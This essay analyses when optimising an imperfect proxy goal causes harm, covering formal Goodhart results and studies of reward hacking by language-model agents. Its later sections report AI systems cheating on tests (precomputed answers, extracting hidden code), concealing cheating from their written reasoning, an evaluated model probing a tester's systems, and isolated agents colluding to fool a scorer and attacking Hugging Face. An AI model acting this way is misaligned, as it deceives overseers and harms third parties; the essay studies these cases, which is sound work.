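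## Does stronger optimisation of an imperfect goal always end badly?

Even if AI systems go far beyond human level, the case for danger still needs step 4, the claim that stronger pursuit of an imperfect goal does more harm. The mathematical results on this are mixed, although people often cite Goodhart's law as if it settled the question. Depending on how the imperfect goal differs from the intended one, stronger optimisation can keep helping indefinitely, stop helping, or do enormous damage.

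### Two ways for a proxy to be wrong

The simplest model gives every option a true value and an error, which add up to its proxy score:

proxy score = true value + error

To optimise, someone discards every option that scores below a threshold. The options could be job applicants, answers to a question or trained AI models. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure.

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the true value is then half the score, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 and one that scores 8 is worth 4. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it causes disappointment rather than harm. Raising the score required for selection still improves the average result, however high it already is.

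Now suppose the proxy is exactly right for 999 options in every thousand but overrates the remaining one by 10 points, perhaps because of a bug in the grading software. True values follow the same bell curve as before. If *t* is the threshold, the average true value of the options that pass is very nearly:

0.999 × φ(*t*) / (0.999 × Q(*t*) + 0.001)

Here φ(*t*) is the height of the bell curve at *t*, and Q(*t*) is the share of the curve above *t*. The denominator is the share of all options that pass, including practically all the overrated ones. The overrated options add nothing to the numerator because their true values average 0. At a threshold of 3, the formula gives 0.00443 / 0.00235, or about 1.89.

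| Threshold | Bell-curve errors | One option in 1,000 overrated by 10 | Overrated options are also bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 | −4.72 |

In the last column, the overrated options have an average true value of −5 and an error of +15, so they still score about 10.

When the overrated options are harmless, stronger selection improves the outcome until the threshold reaches about 2.4, which roughly one option in 120 passes. Above that, the outcome worsens as overrated options displace good ones. They make up 4% of the options that pass a threshold of 2, 43% at 3 and 97% at 4. A threshold of 4 selects about the top thousandth of options, and a person could sort a thousand options by hand, so this collapse doesn't require a superintelligence, let alone unlimited capability.

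When the overrated options are bad, the same pressure does serious harm. But at thresholds of 1 and 2, the last two columns are nearly the same, so someone who tested the proxy only under mild pressure would get little warning. Checking how well the proxy tracks the true value across all options wouldn't help much either, because the proxy that fails has the higher correlation. It is 0.95 when one in a thousand options is overrated by 10, and only 0.71 with bell-curve errors.

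In the case with harmless overrated options, the average true value partly recovers under very high pressure. At a threshold of 12, almost all the options that pass are overrated ones with a true value above 2, and the average climbs back to 2.37. Only one option in 44,000 passes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar second rise in numerical calculations for another type of error, though they warn that the calculations may not be reliable.

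### Heavy and light tails

An error of fixed size is a simplification. If errors can be any size, the effect of very strong pressure depends partly on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, define four possible outcomes as the threshold rises towards its maximum:

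| Regime | What happens under extreme pressure |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the true value rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The proxy stops being informative among the top scorers, but the true value still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The true value falls to its minimum |

Stronger optimisation is benign when an option's true value and the error in its proxy score follow independent bell curves. Among options that score above 20, nearly all score barely above 20, so the small differences between their scores are a poor guide to which is best. The proxy still works because the group as a whole is far better than average.

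If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values don't, the result is the weak regime. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail. As the threshold rises, the selected options get better at first and then worse, until they are no better than options picked at random. This happens because a very high score, such as 100, must be almost entirely error, so it gives almost no information about the true value.

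They call this case strong because, over some range, higher scores go with lower true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the true value falls to its minimum. In the looser sense, "strong Goodhart" can mean merely that all the effort was wasted.

If the true values have the heavier tail, more pressure makes the proxy better. This might hold for research ideas, if a few are worth thousands of times more than the rest. When both tails are heavy but the errors' tail is heavier, pressure eventually backfires, though sometimes only when it is very strong. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it backfired only when selecting about one option in four million.

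They also suggest a much more cautious rule for errors with thick tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule can't hold in general, because in the earlier example with harmless overrated options it would have stopped selection at about the top third, but selection kept helping until nearly the top 1%.

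### Errors that favour bad options

Except in the table's last column, the errors so far have been independent of the true values. When they are, selection can never do worse on average than picking at random, because a higher true value always makes an option more likely to pass. Heavy-tailed errors can remove all the benefit of optimising, but errors make the average result worse than random only if they favour bad options.

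If everything follows a bell curve, even that is not much of a threat. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the average true value of the options above a high threshold *m*:

average true value ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the true values, *b* is the variance of the errors, and *c* is the covariance between them. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives half of *m*, as before. The result is negative only if *a* + *c* is negative, meaning that high scores went with low true values before any optimisation. Nobody would knowingly choose such a proxy. So with bell curves, a proxy that is useful at first remains useful under stronger optimisation.

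With heavy-tailed errors, a useful proxy can turn harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the worst options tend to get the largest errors, and the average true value of the selected options falls from 1 towards its minimum of 0 as the selection threshold rises. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the average is about 0.01 for one heavy tail and about 0.001 for a lighter one. The lighter tail does more damage because a huge error then requires an even worse option, so heavier tails don't always make Goodhart's law worse.

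El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the damage can be unlimited. In their worst case, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so the proxy seems equally reliable for good and bad options. But worse options have heavier-tailed errors. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity. The proof requires that there be no limit on how bad options can be, as well as no limit on capability.

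They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users get hooked on what they have already watched. The proxy used the same formula for users' satisfaction as the true goal but underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They don't treat this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy can correlate strongly with the goal and still fail badly when optimised because one number in it is wrong.

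### Staying close to the original model

AI developers already limit optimisation in one common training method. They train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train a language model to get high rewards. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model behaves differently from the original model, to stop it from straying into answers that the reward model can't score reliably. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

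Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the reward has a heavy tail. For example, a model might behave normally except that one answer in 100,000 is gibberish that the reward model overrates by a million points. This raises its average reward by 10. If the original model would have produced such an answer once in 10¹⁸ tries, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If the answer were overrated by a thousand points instead, the model would have to give it once in a hundred times for the same gain. The divergence would then be about 0.15 if the original rate was one in a billion. So rarer answers with more extreme overrating can raise the average reward by the same amount with a smaller penalty, while the answers as a whole are no better than before.

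If the errors have light tails and are independent of true value, the true value can instead rise without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that arbitrarily good answers exist.

The independence condition is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of true value and have light tails. Even so, the highest scores go to mediocre options with lucky errors, so strong selection picks those instead of the excellent ones. The average true value therefore stops rising as selection gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues put its eventual level at 0, although a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range.

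To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Most of their tests suggested light tails. For example, one model's rewards for 16,000 chatbot texts roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards and found none that would let a model earn a high reward while incurring little penalty. But the reward models were small even for 2024, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other researchers had already found that over-optimising against such models lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true value.

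Capping rewards would prevent this type of failure but can create another. Financial returns have heavy tails, but a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for losing a million pounds as for losing a billion.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Errors naturally favour bad options when a proxy omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which a person cares about several features of the world, a robot's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all these features.

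Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. Community well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure. The squared values of the four features can add up to at most 100. The figures below follow that rule, with starting values chosen for illustration.

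| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the trade is good, because the site gives up 4 points of diversity and well-being for 8 points of revenue and quality. Later it gives up 10 points for about 4. The algorithm keeps going because its goal doesn't include diversity or well-being.

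Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends at its minimum, though they note that this minimum might be tolerable. They also worked out when optimising an incomplete goal is certain to cause an arbitrarily large loss. The omitted features must be able to fall far enough, and gains elsewhere must eventually fail to make up for the loss. If a site could always swap one point of well-being for one point of revenue, the true total would never change. The theorem therefore requires something like diminishing returns, which are common but not universal.

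Including every feature people care about in a system's goal does not guarantee safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to such goals and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy can still exist. It also gives a simple example in which the state the proxy ranks highest is the one people rank lowest. Such examples prove a proxy can be this bad, but not that training tends to produce one.

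A small mistake in the goal can be enough to make strong optimisation end badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy is correct everywhere except at one stepping stone on the way to its real goal. The proxy gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the reward for the goal. If the goal is worth 100 points and the agent needs about 1,000 steps to get back for another try after reaching it, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 points a step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. A strong optimiser therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. Similarly, a person who works for money in order to enjoy life can end up only making money.

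### How much information does a safe goal need?

These models all assume a particular kind of mistake. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask more broadly how much designers would have to tell a highly capable system about their wishes to make it safe.

Their theory covers goals that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about. The system knows its environment perfectly and picks the plan that scores best on the proxy. True values lie between −1 and 1. They compare two levels of performance.

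**Contemporary value** is the best a system can do on average without any information about the environment or people's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe.

**Primordial value** is the value people get when a system competently pursues a goal unrelated to their wishes. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues expect this outcome to be much worse for people than that of the robot that falls over.

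They set a safety threshold between these two levels and call anything below it a catastrophe, so on this definition disasters come from competence. Their example is an AI that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its goal is based on the number of outages and the results of simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety settings that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Random changes to the code would probably never have got past review. The designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but there may be far too many others to list.

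Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about people's wishes:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [*s* log₂(*s*/*b*) + (1 − *s*) log₂((1 − *s*)/(1 − *b*))]

Here *s* is the safety threshold. The baseline *b* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and it is small if nearly all outcomes are bad. The attainability *p* is the highest chance a capable system would have of bringing about any single outcome if it tried.

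The designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank them all, and the system takes the highest-ranked one it can achieve. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the system may have to go about a million places down the ranking to find it. A large share of those million outcomes must therefore be safe, and the designers have to supply information about each of them.

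With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

An attainability of one in a million raises this minimum to about 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. A safe goal might need far more, but a minimum of this size does not show that safety is out of reach.

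Marklund and colleagues call the required amount prohibitive because they have much larger numbers in mind. In the grid example, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe goal might need millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full can take far more information than picking out a safe one. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough to pick one out, however long its full description. Their conclusion holds only if safe outcomes are far rarer than in the calculation above, or if any particular outcome is much harder to attain. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises the minimum only to about 2.4 megabytes. For the minimum to reach a terabyte with an attainability of one in a million, the baseline would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 million.

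Such rarity isn't absurd. Nearly all possible sequences of sensor readings from a power grid are gibberish, and few of the rest describe a grid that works. But a short rule can exclude gibberish, and Theorem 1 doesn't allow short rules because it assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is.

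Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their Theorem 2, they sort outcomes into groups, where outcomes in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. They argue that the minimum would stay just as large because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme version of this assumption, either every outcome in a group is possible or none is, which seems doubtful for broad groups. For example, "the lights stay on all year" covers countless combinations of weather and demand. No system could choose the exact combination, but a good one could nearly always keep the lights on. If a capable system could reach some group half the time, the minimum would fall to about 5 bits.

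The theorem also assumes that designers fix the goal once, before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues propose that systems should instead keep learning what people want. Designers could give feedback while they watch the system act, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up clues from its surroundings. They have not proved that this prevents catastrophe and leave that to future work.

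Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some theoretical support. In their model, a person who keeps changing the proxy based on how resources are currently divided can end up better off overall, even under pessimistic assumptions about the robot. The website's designers, for instance, could switch the goal to well-being before it fell too far. This works only if they notice in time and the system accepts the change (see step 5).

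### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the system pursuing it is suitably limited.

The limited system starts by choosing at random among the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing. It then shifts towards plans with higher proxy scores, but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the random choice. A number λ sets how much weight the proxy gets, and so controls the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy that can be specified within that number of bits, combined with some setting of λ, beats the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting plans sometimes differ in how good they really are.

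Mild optimisation of an imperfect goal can help. When several plans look equally good, even weak evidence about which is better will improve the choice, and mild optimisation leaves the system too close to its starting point to do anything extreme. The website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also did best under moderate optimisation.

This counts against the idea that every imperfect goal is dangerous at every level of optimisation pressure. However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy and setting exist, and the gain from using them might be tiny. It gives developers no way to find that proxy and setting, or to check whether the proxy they already have is suitable.

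### A deliberate limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues argue that the proxy always differs from what the developers want, and that the tail of this error determines how bad the result will be. Nobody can measure that tail, because nobody can write down the true goal. They conclude that the strong regime is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and that developers need to limit optimisation deliberately because they can't locate the breaking point in advance.

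If nobody can measure the error, it might belong to any of the four regimes, including the benign one. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that stronger optimisation will end badly, so it is a weak basis for treating a bad outcome as the default.

A further reason they give is that human preferences are complicated and the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But having many dimensions does not by itself produce heavy tails, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a bell curve. A better reason to expect extreme errors would be feedback between an algorithm and its users, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest can create power laws.

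Maier and colleagues also write that avoiding the strong regime requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. That is too strict. If independent bell-curve errors are spread ten times as widely as the true values, each extra point of proxy score still adds about 0.01 points of true value, so the proxy is very inefficient but never harmful. Even a heavy-tailed error can't make the result worse than random choice if it is independent. To show that harm is the default, they would need to show that large errors tend to favour bad options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy omits some features, gives a good argument for this, at least where resources are scarce. It seems stronger than the argument about tails, and Maier and colleagues mention such features too.

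Maier and colleagues say developers can't find the breaking point *in advance*, but developers might find it as they go, by raising the optimisation pressure in steps and inspecting the options selected. In the example with one overrated option in a thousand, a random check of ten options that passed a threshold of 3 would find at least one overrated option 99.6% of the time. At a threshold of 2, where selection still helps, the chance is 35%. Such checks work only if inspectors can recognise a bad option. Maier and colleagues would reply that a capable system may work around its inspectors and that a loss of control can't be undone. If so, the case for a limit depends more on irreversible harm than on Goodhart's law.

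A limit can make sense even if the strong regime is unlikely. Suppose developers are at a threshold of 2 and don't know whether their proxy has bell-curve errors or the harmful errors in the last column of the first table. Moving to a threshold of 4 gains 0.89 points if the errors are bell-curve and loses 6.78 if they are harmful, so the move loses on average if the probability of harmful errors is above about 12%. If the disaster were worse, a much smaller probability would be enough. Maier and colleagues therefore need to claim only that nobody can show failure to be sufficiently improbable, not that failure is the default, though who should have to show this is disputed.

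Choosing the limit is harder. Maier and colleagues want early stopping to leave a safety margin before the breaking point, but they also say that nobody knows where that point is. In the last column of the table, a limit of 2 would work well, but a limit of 3 would already be too late.

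## Do more capable systems exploit flawed goals more?

We can't tell from theory alone whether optimising an imperfect goal more strongly does harm, because the answer depends on errors that nobody can measure in advance. In some experiments so far, more capable systems exploited flawed goals more, and in others they exploited them less. Among current models, training seems to matter at least as much as capability, but a more capable system can do more damage when it does look for a shortcut.

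### Agents in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxies for the true goals in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true goal. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

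In one traffic test, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. The agent controlled a car about to join a motorway. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose nine cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If a tenth car merges and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If the tenth car stops and the others stay at 30, the average is 27, but the tenth car never completes its commute.

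For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents did worse on the true goal. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A developer who extrapolated from the smaller agents would not have predicted it.

Some of the five cases are not alarming. In the diabetes test, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They did worse on the true goal only because that goal was to save the patient money and they used more insulin. In the COVID test, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did worse on the true goal because, unlike the proxy, it counted the political damage from restricting people before many were visibly ill. Some health officials might prefer those agents. Still, both cases fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model,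 in which an optimiser gives up whatever its goal omits.

The other four proxies showed no such drop. One rewarded a plane in Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and also scored more points in the game, which was the true goal. Another Riverraid proxy looked harmless as the networks grew, but training an agent on it for longer eventually lowered the true score, so a proxy that is safe with larger networks can still fail with longer training.

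Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. This is a problem for raising optimisation pressure in steps and inspecting the results. A person would notice a car parked on a slip road, but might not notice a subtler change in time.

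### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI optimised language models' answers against a reward model in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

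Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) replaced the human raters. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those choices. The large model's score counted as the true score, and the smaller models served as proxies for it.

The paper measures optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. It found that these formulas fit the gain *R* in the true score:

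best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Roughly, *α* describes how much optimisation helps at first, and *β* describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. In the best-of-*n* formula, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

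For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so we can calculate how many answers each distance requires. The table uses the illustrative values *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. If the proxy's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the true score would keep rising too, so errors of that kind can't explain why it doesn't. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

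Larger reward models were harder to exploit. *β* fell smoothly as they grew. In the best-of-*n* formula, halving *β* doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

The paper optimised language models of two sizes, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same reward model. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. But its true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same. So for a given amount of optimisation, the more capable model did not exploit the reward model more. This is only weak evidence about today's systems, because the paper tested just two sizes.

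All these results depend on a "true" score that was itself the output of a model. The experiment shows what happens when a small model imitates a larger one imperfectly, but it leaves out the gap between what raters approve and what people want, as when a rater prefers an answer that only looks correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to apply to human raters.

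Later studies found regular curves in other set-ups, but they have the same weakness of using a model in place of human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 was the judge, and a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula, which includes the amount of preference data, explains 97–99% of the variation in the results.

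The benefit of larger reward models is less reliable outside a controlled experiment. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight published reward models pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit typical weaknesses of reward models. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 68% to 84%. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse in most categories than models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues changed only the size of the reward model, whereas these eight also differ in their training, which may matter more than size.

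### Rising rates

Reward hacking by current language models usually means cheating on a test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 39 of 128 runs, about 30%, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one task, which rewarded fast code, o3 hacked in all 21 runs, for example by computing the answer beforehand and storing it so that the program seemed fast.

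The steepest rise in reward hacking between generations comes from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which examined five sets of tasks for AI agents. To compare models fairly, it used only tasks that every model in a comparison appeared to pass, then counted how many of those passes came from reward hacking. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, reward hacking accounted for 12 of 49 apparent passes by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 36 of 49 by its later Claude Fable 5.

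That difference is much too large to be chance. However, the tests gave some models more access than others to the internet or to a program's past versions, where they may find a solution to copy. The trend also reversed with the next releases, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The largest fall was again among Anthropic's models on SWE-Bench Pro. The newer models were hardly less capable than the ones they followed, so capability alone can't explain both the rise and the fall.

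Cheating has become common enough to spoil measurements of capability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (the length of task the model completes half the time) and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
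|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three robust, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A developer who counted only passed tests would have concluded that the model was far ahead.

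### Flat and falling rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no consistent link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which models have to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time. AISI concludes that this behaviour depends on the details of training as well as on raw capability.

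Several other tests found less hacking by stronger models:

- *EvilGenie* (2025) set models programming problems that they could pass by cheating. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less.
- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined low rates of hacking with high rates of honest wins.
- *SpecBench* (2026) compared programs' scores on tests that the models could see with their scores on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap.

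The last result partly reflects skill. A weak programmer may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without trying to cheat, so the gap between visible and hidden test results would shrink as models improve even if their willingness to cheat stayed the same.

Anthropic measures hacking by giving its models programming tasks with no honest solution. The figures below come from *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, an outsider's account of Anthropic's report on its tests of that model.

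| Model | Hacking rate with no special instruction | With an instruction not to hack | Hacking prevented by the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 44% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 47% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 72% |

Without an instruction not to hack, the hacking rates hardly changed. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests around 40 attempts per figure. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts. The change was larger when the models were told not to hack, and Opus 4.7 then hacked a third as often as Opus 4.6.

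An instruction can also fail to reduce hacking. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports hacking rates on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

These results count against a simple rule that more capable systems hack more. They also show that developers can reduce the problem, at least on the tests they use. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be well aligned overall, with a rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as its predecessor's, even though it was broadly more capable. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it also reported some increases in misaligned behaviour.

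### What else changes with capability

A new model usually differs from the last one in training as well as capability, so the best comparison would change only the training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, cites a comparison close to this. On a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. If this result is typical, a developer could make a model exploit loopholes far more often, or perhaps far less often, without changing its size much. But the result comes from one family of models on one test, and the survey does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

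How often a system exploits a flawed goal also depends on the task. METR found that o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another of METR's task collections. One possible reason is that o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

A model's overall hacking rate can fall even as it becomes more likely to hack the problems it can't solve. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems honestly and hacks 20% of the rest, which makes 10 hacks. Its successor solves 90 honestly and hacks 40% of the rest, which makes 4. The overall rate has fallen by more than half, although the successor is twice as likely to cheat when it gets stuck. *EvilGenie* could not rule out this kind of effect, since hacking may move to harder problems as models improve.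 Anthropic's impossible tasks avoid this confound because no model can solve them honestly, and on those tasks the hacking rate without an instruction was roughly flat.

The wording of a task can also change how often a model hacks it. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a participant in a short AI safety course found that o3 hacked in 10 out of 10 runs of one task. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but describing the situation differently cut the number to 3 out of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, but the drop is large enough to cast doubt on comparisons between tests with different instructions.

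Finally, counts of hacks leave out the ones nobody detects. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats the resulting counts as minimums. When AISI asked models about their own behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

METR therefore takes some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. It says it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. The worry is reasonable, but we can't use the rate of misbehaviour to judge danger if we count both a rise and a fall as evidence of it. We need tests on which an honest model and a deceptive one would get different results. Planted loopholes help because the testers know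 what an exploit would look like. The low rates in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* are therefore better evidence of restraint than a fall in the number of complaints would be. Even so, a model might recognise a planted loophole as a test, and that study found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

### Shortcuts that lead outside the test

A count of hacks doesn't measure their severity, since using a stored answer counts the same as a break-in. If a new model cheats half as often as the last one but does ten times as much damage each time, the total damage is five times as high. AISI says the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect.

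In one of its own tests, for example, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main motive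 seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents also believed the scorer would check whether they had found their answers legitimately, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

In this example of Goodhart's law, the score was a proxy for skill at a set task, and the agents pursued it by attacking a company that had nothing to do with the task. Capability mattered, because the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, and weaker systems would probably have failed. But nobody ran weaker agents under the same conditions. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, so persistence, rather than general capability, may explain part of what happened.

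METR's account of the motive is also less certain than its account of the events. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text for a few people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They inferred the motive from the messages and reasoning of the agents they were investigating, and AISI's results show that such reasoning can be incomplete.

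Marklund and colleagues point out that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. This still holds for most of the cases above, where a developer can hide the scoring program, close the loophole or add an instruction. But Marklund and colleagues warn that a fix may work in one study and fail under harder conditions, and no experiment has tested these fixes on systems far more capable than today's.

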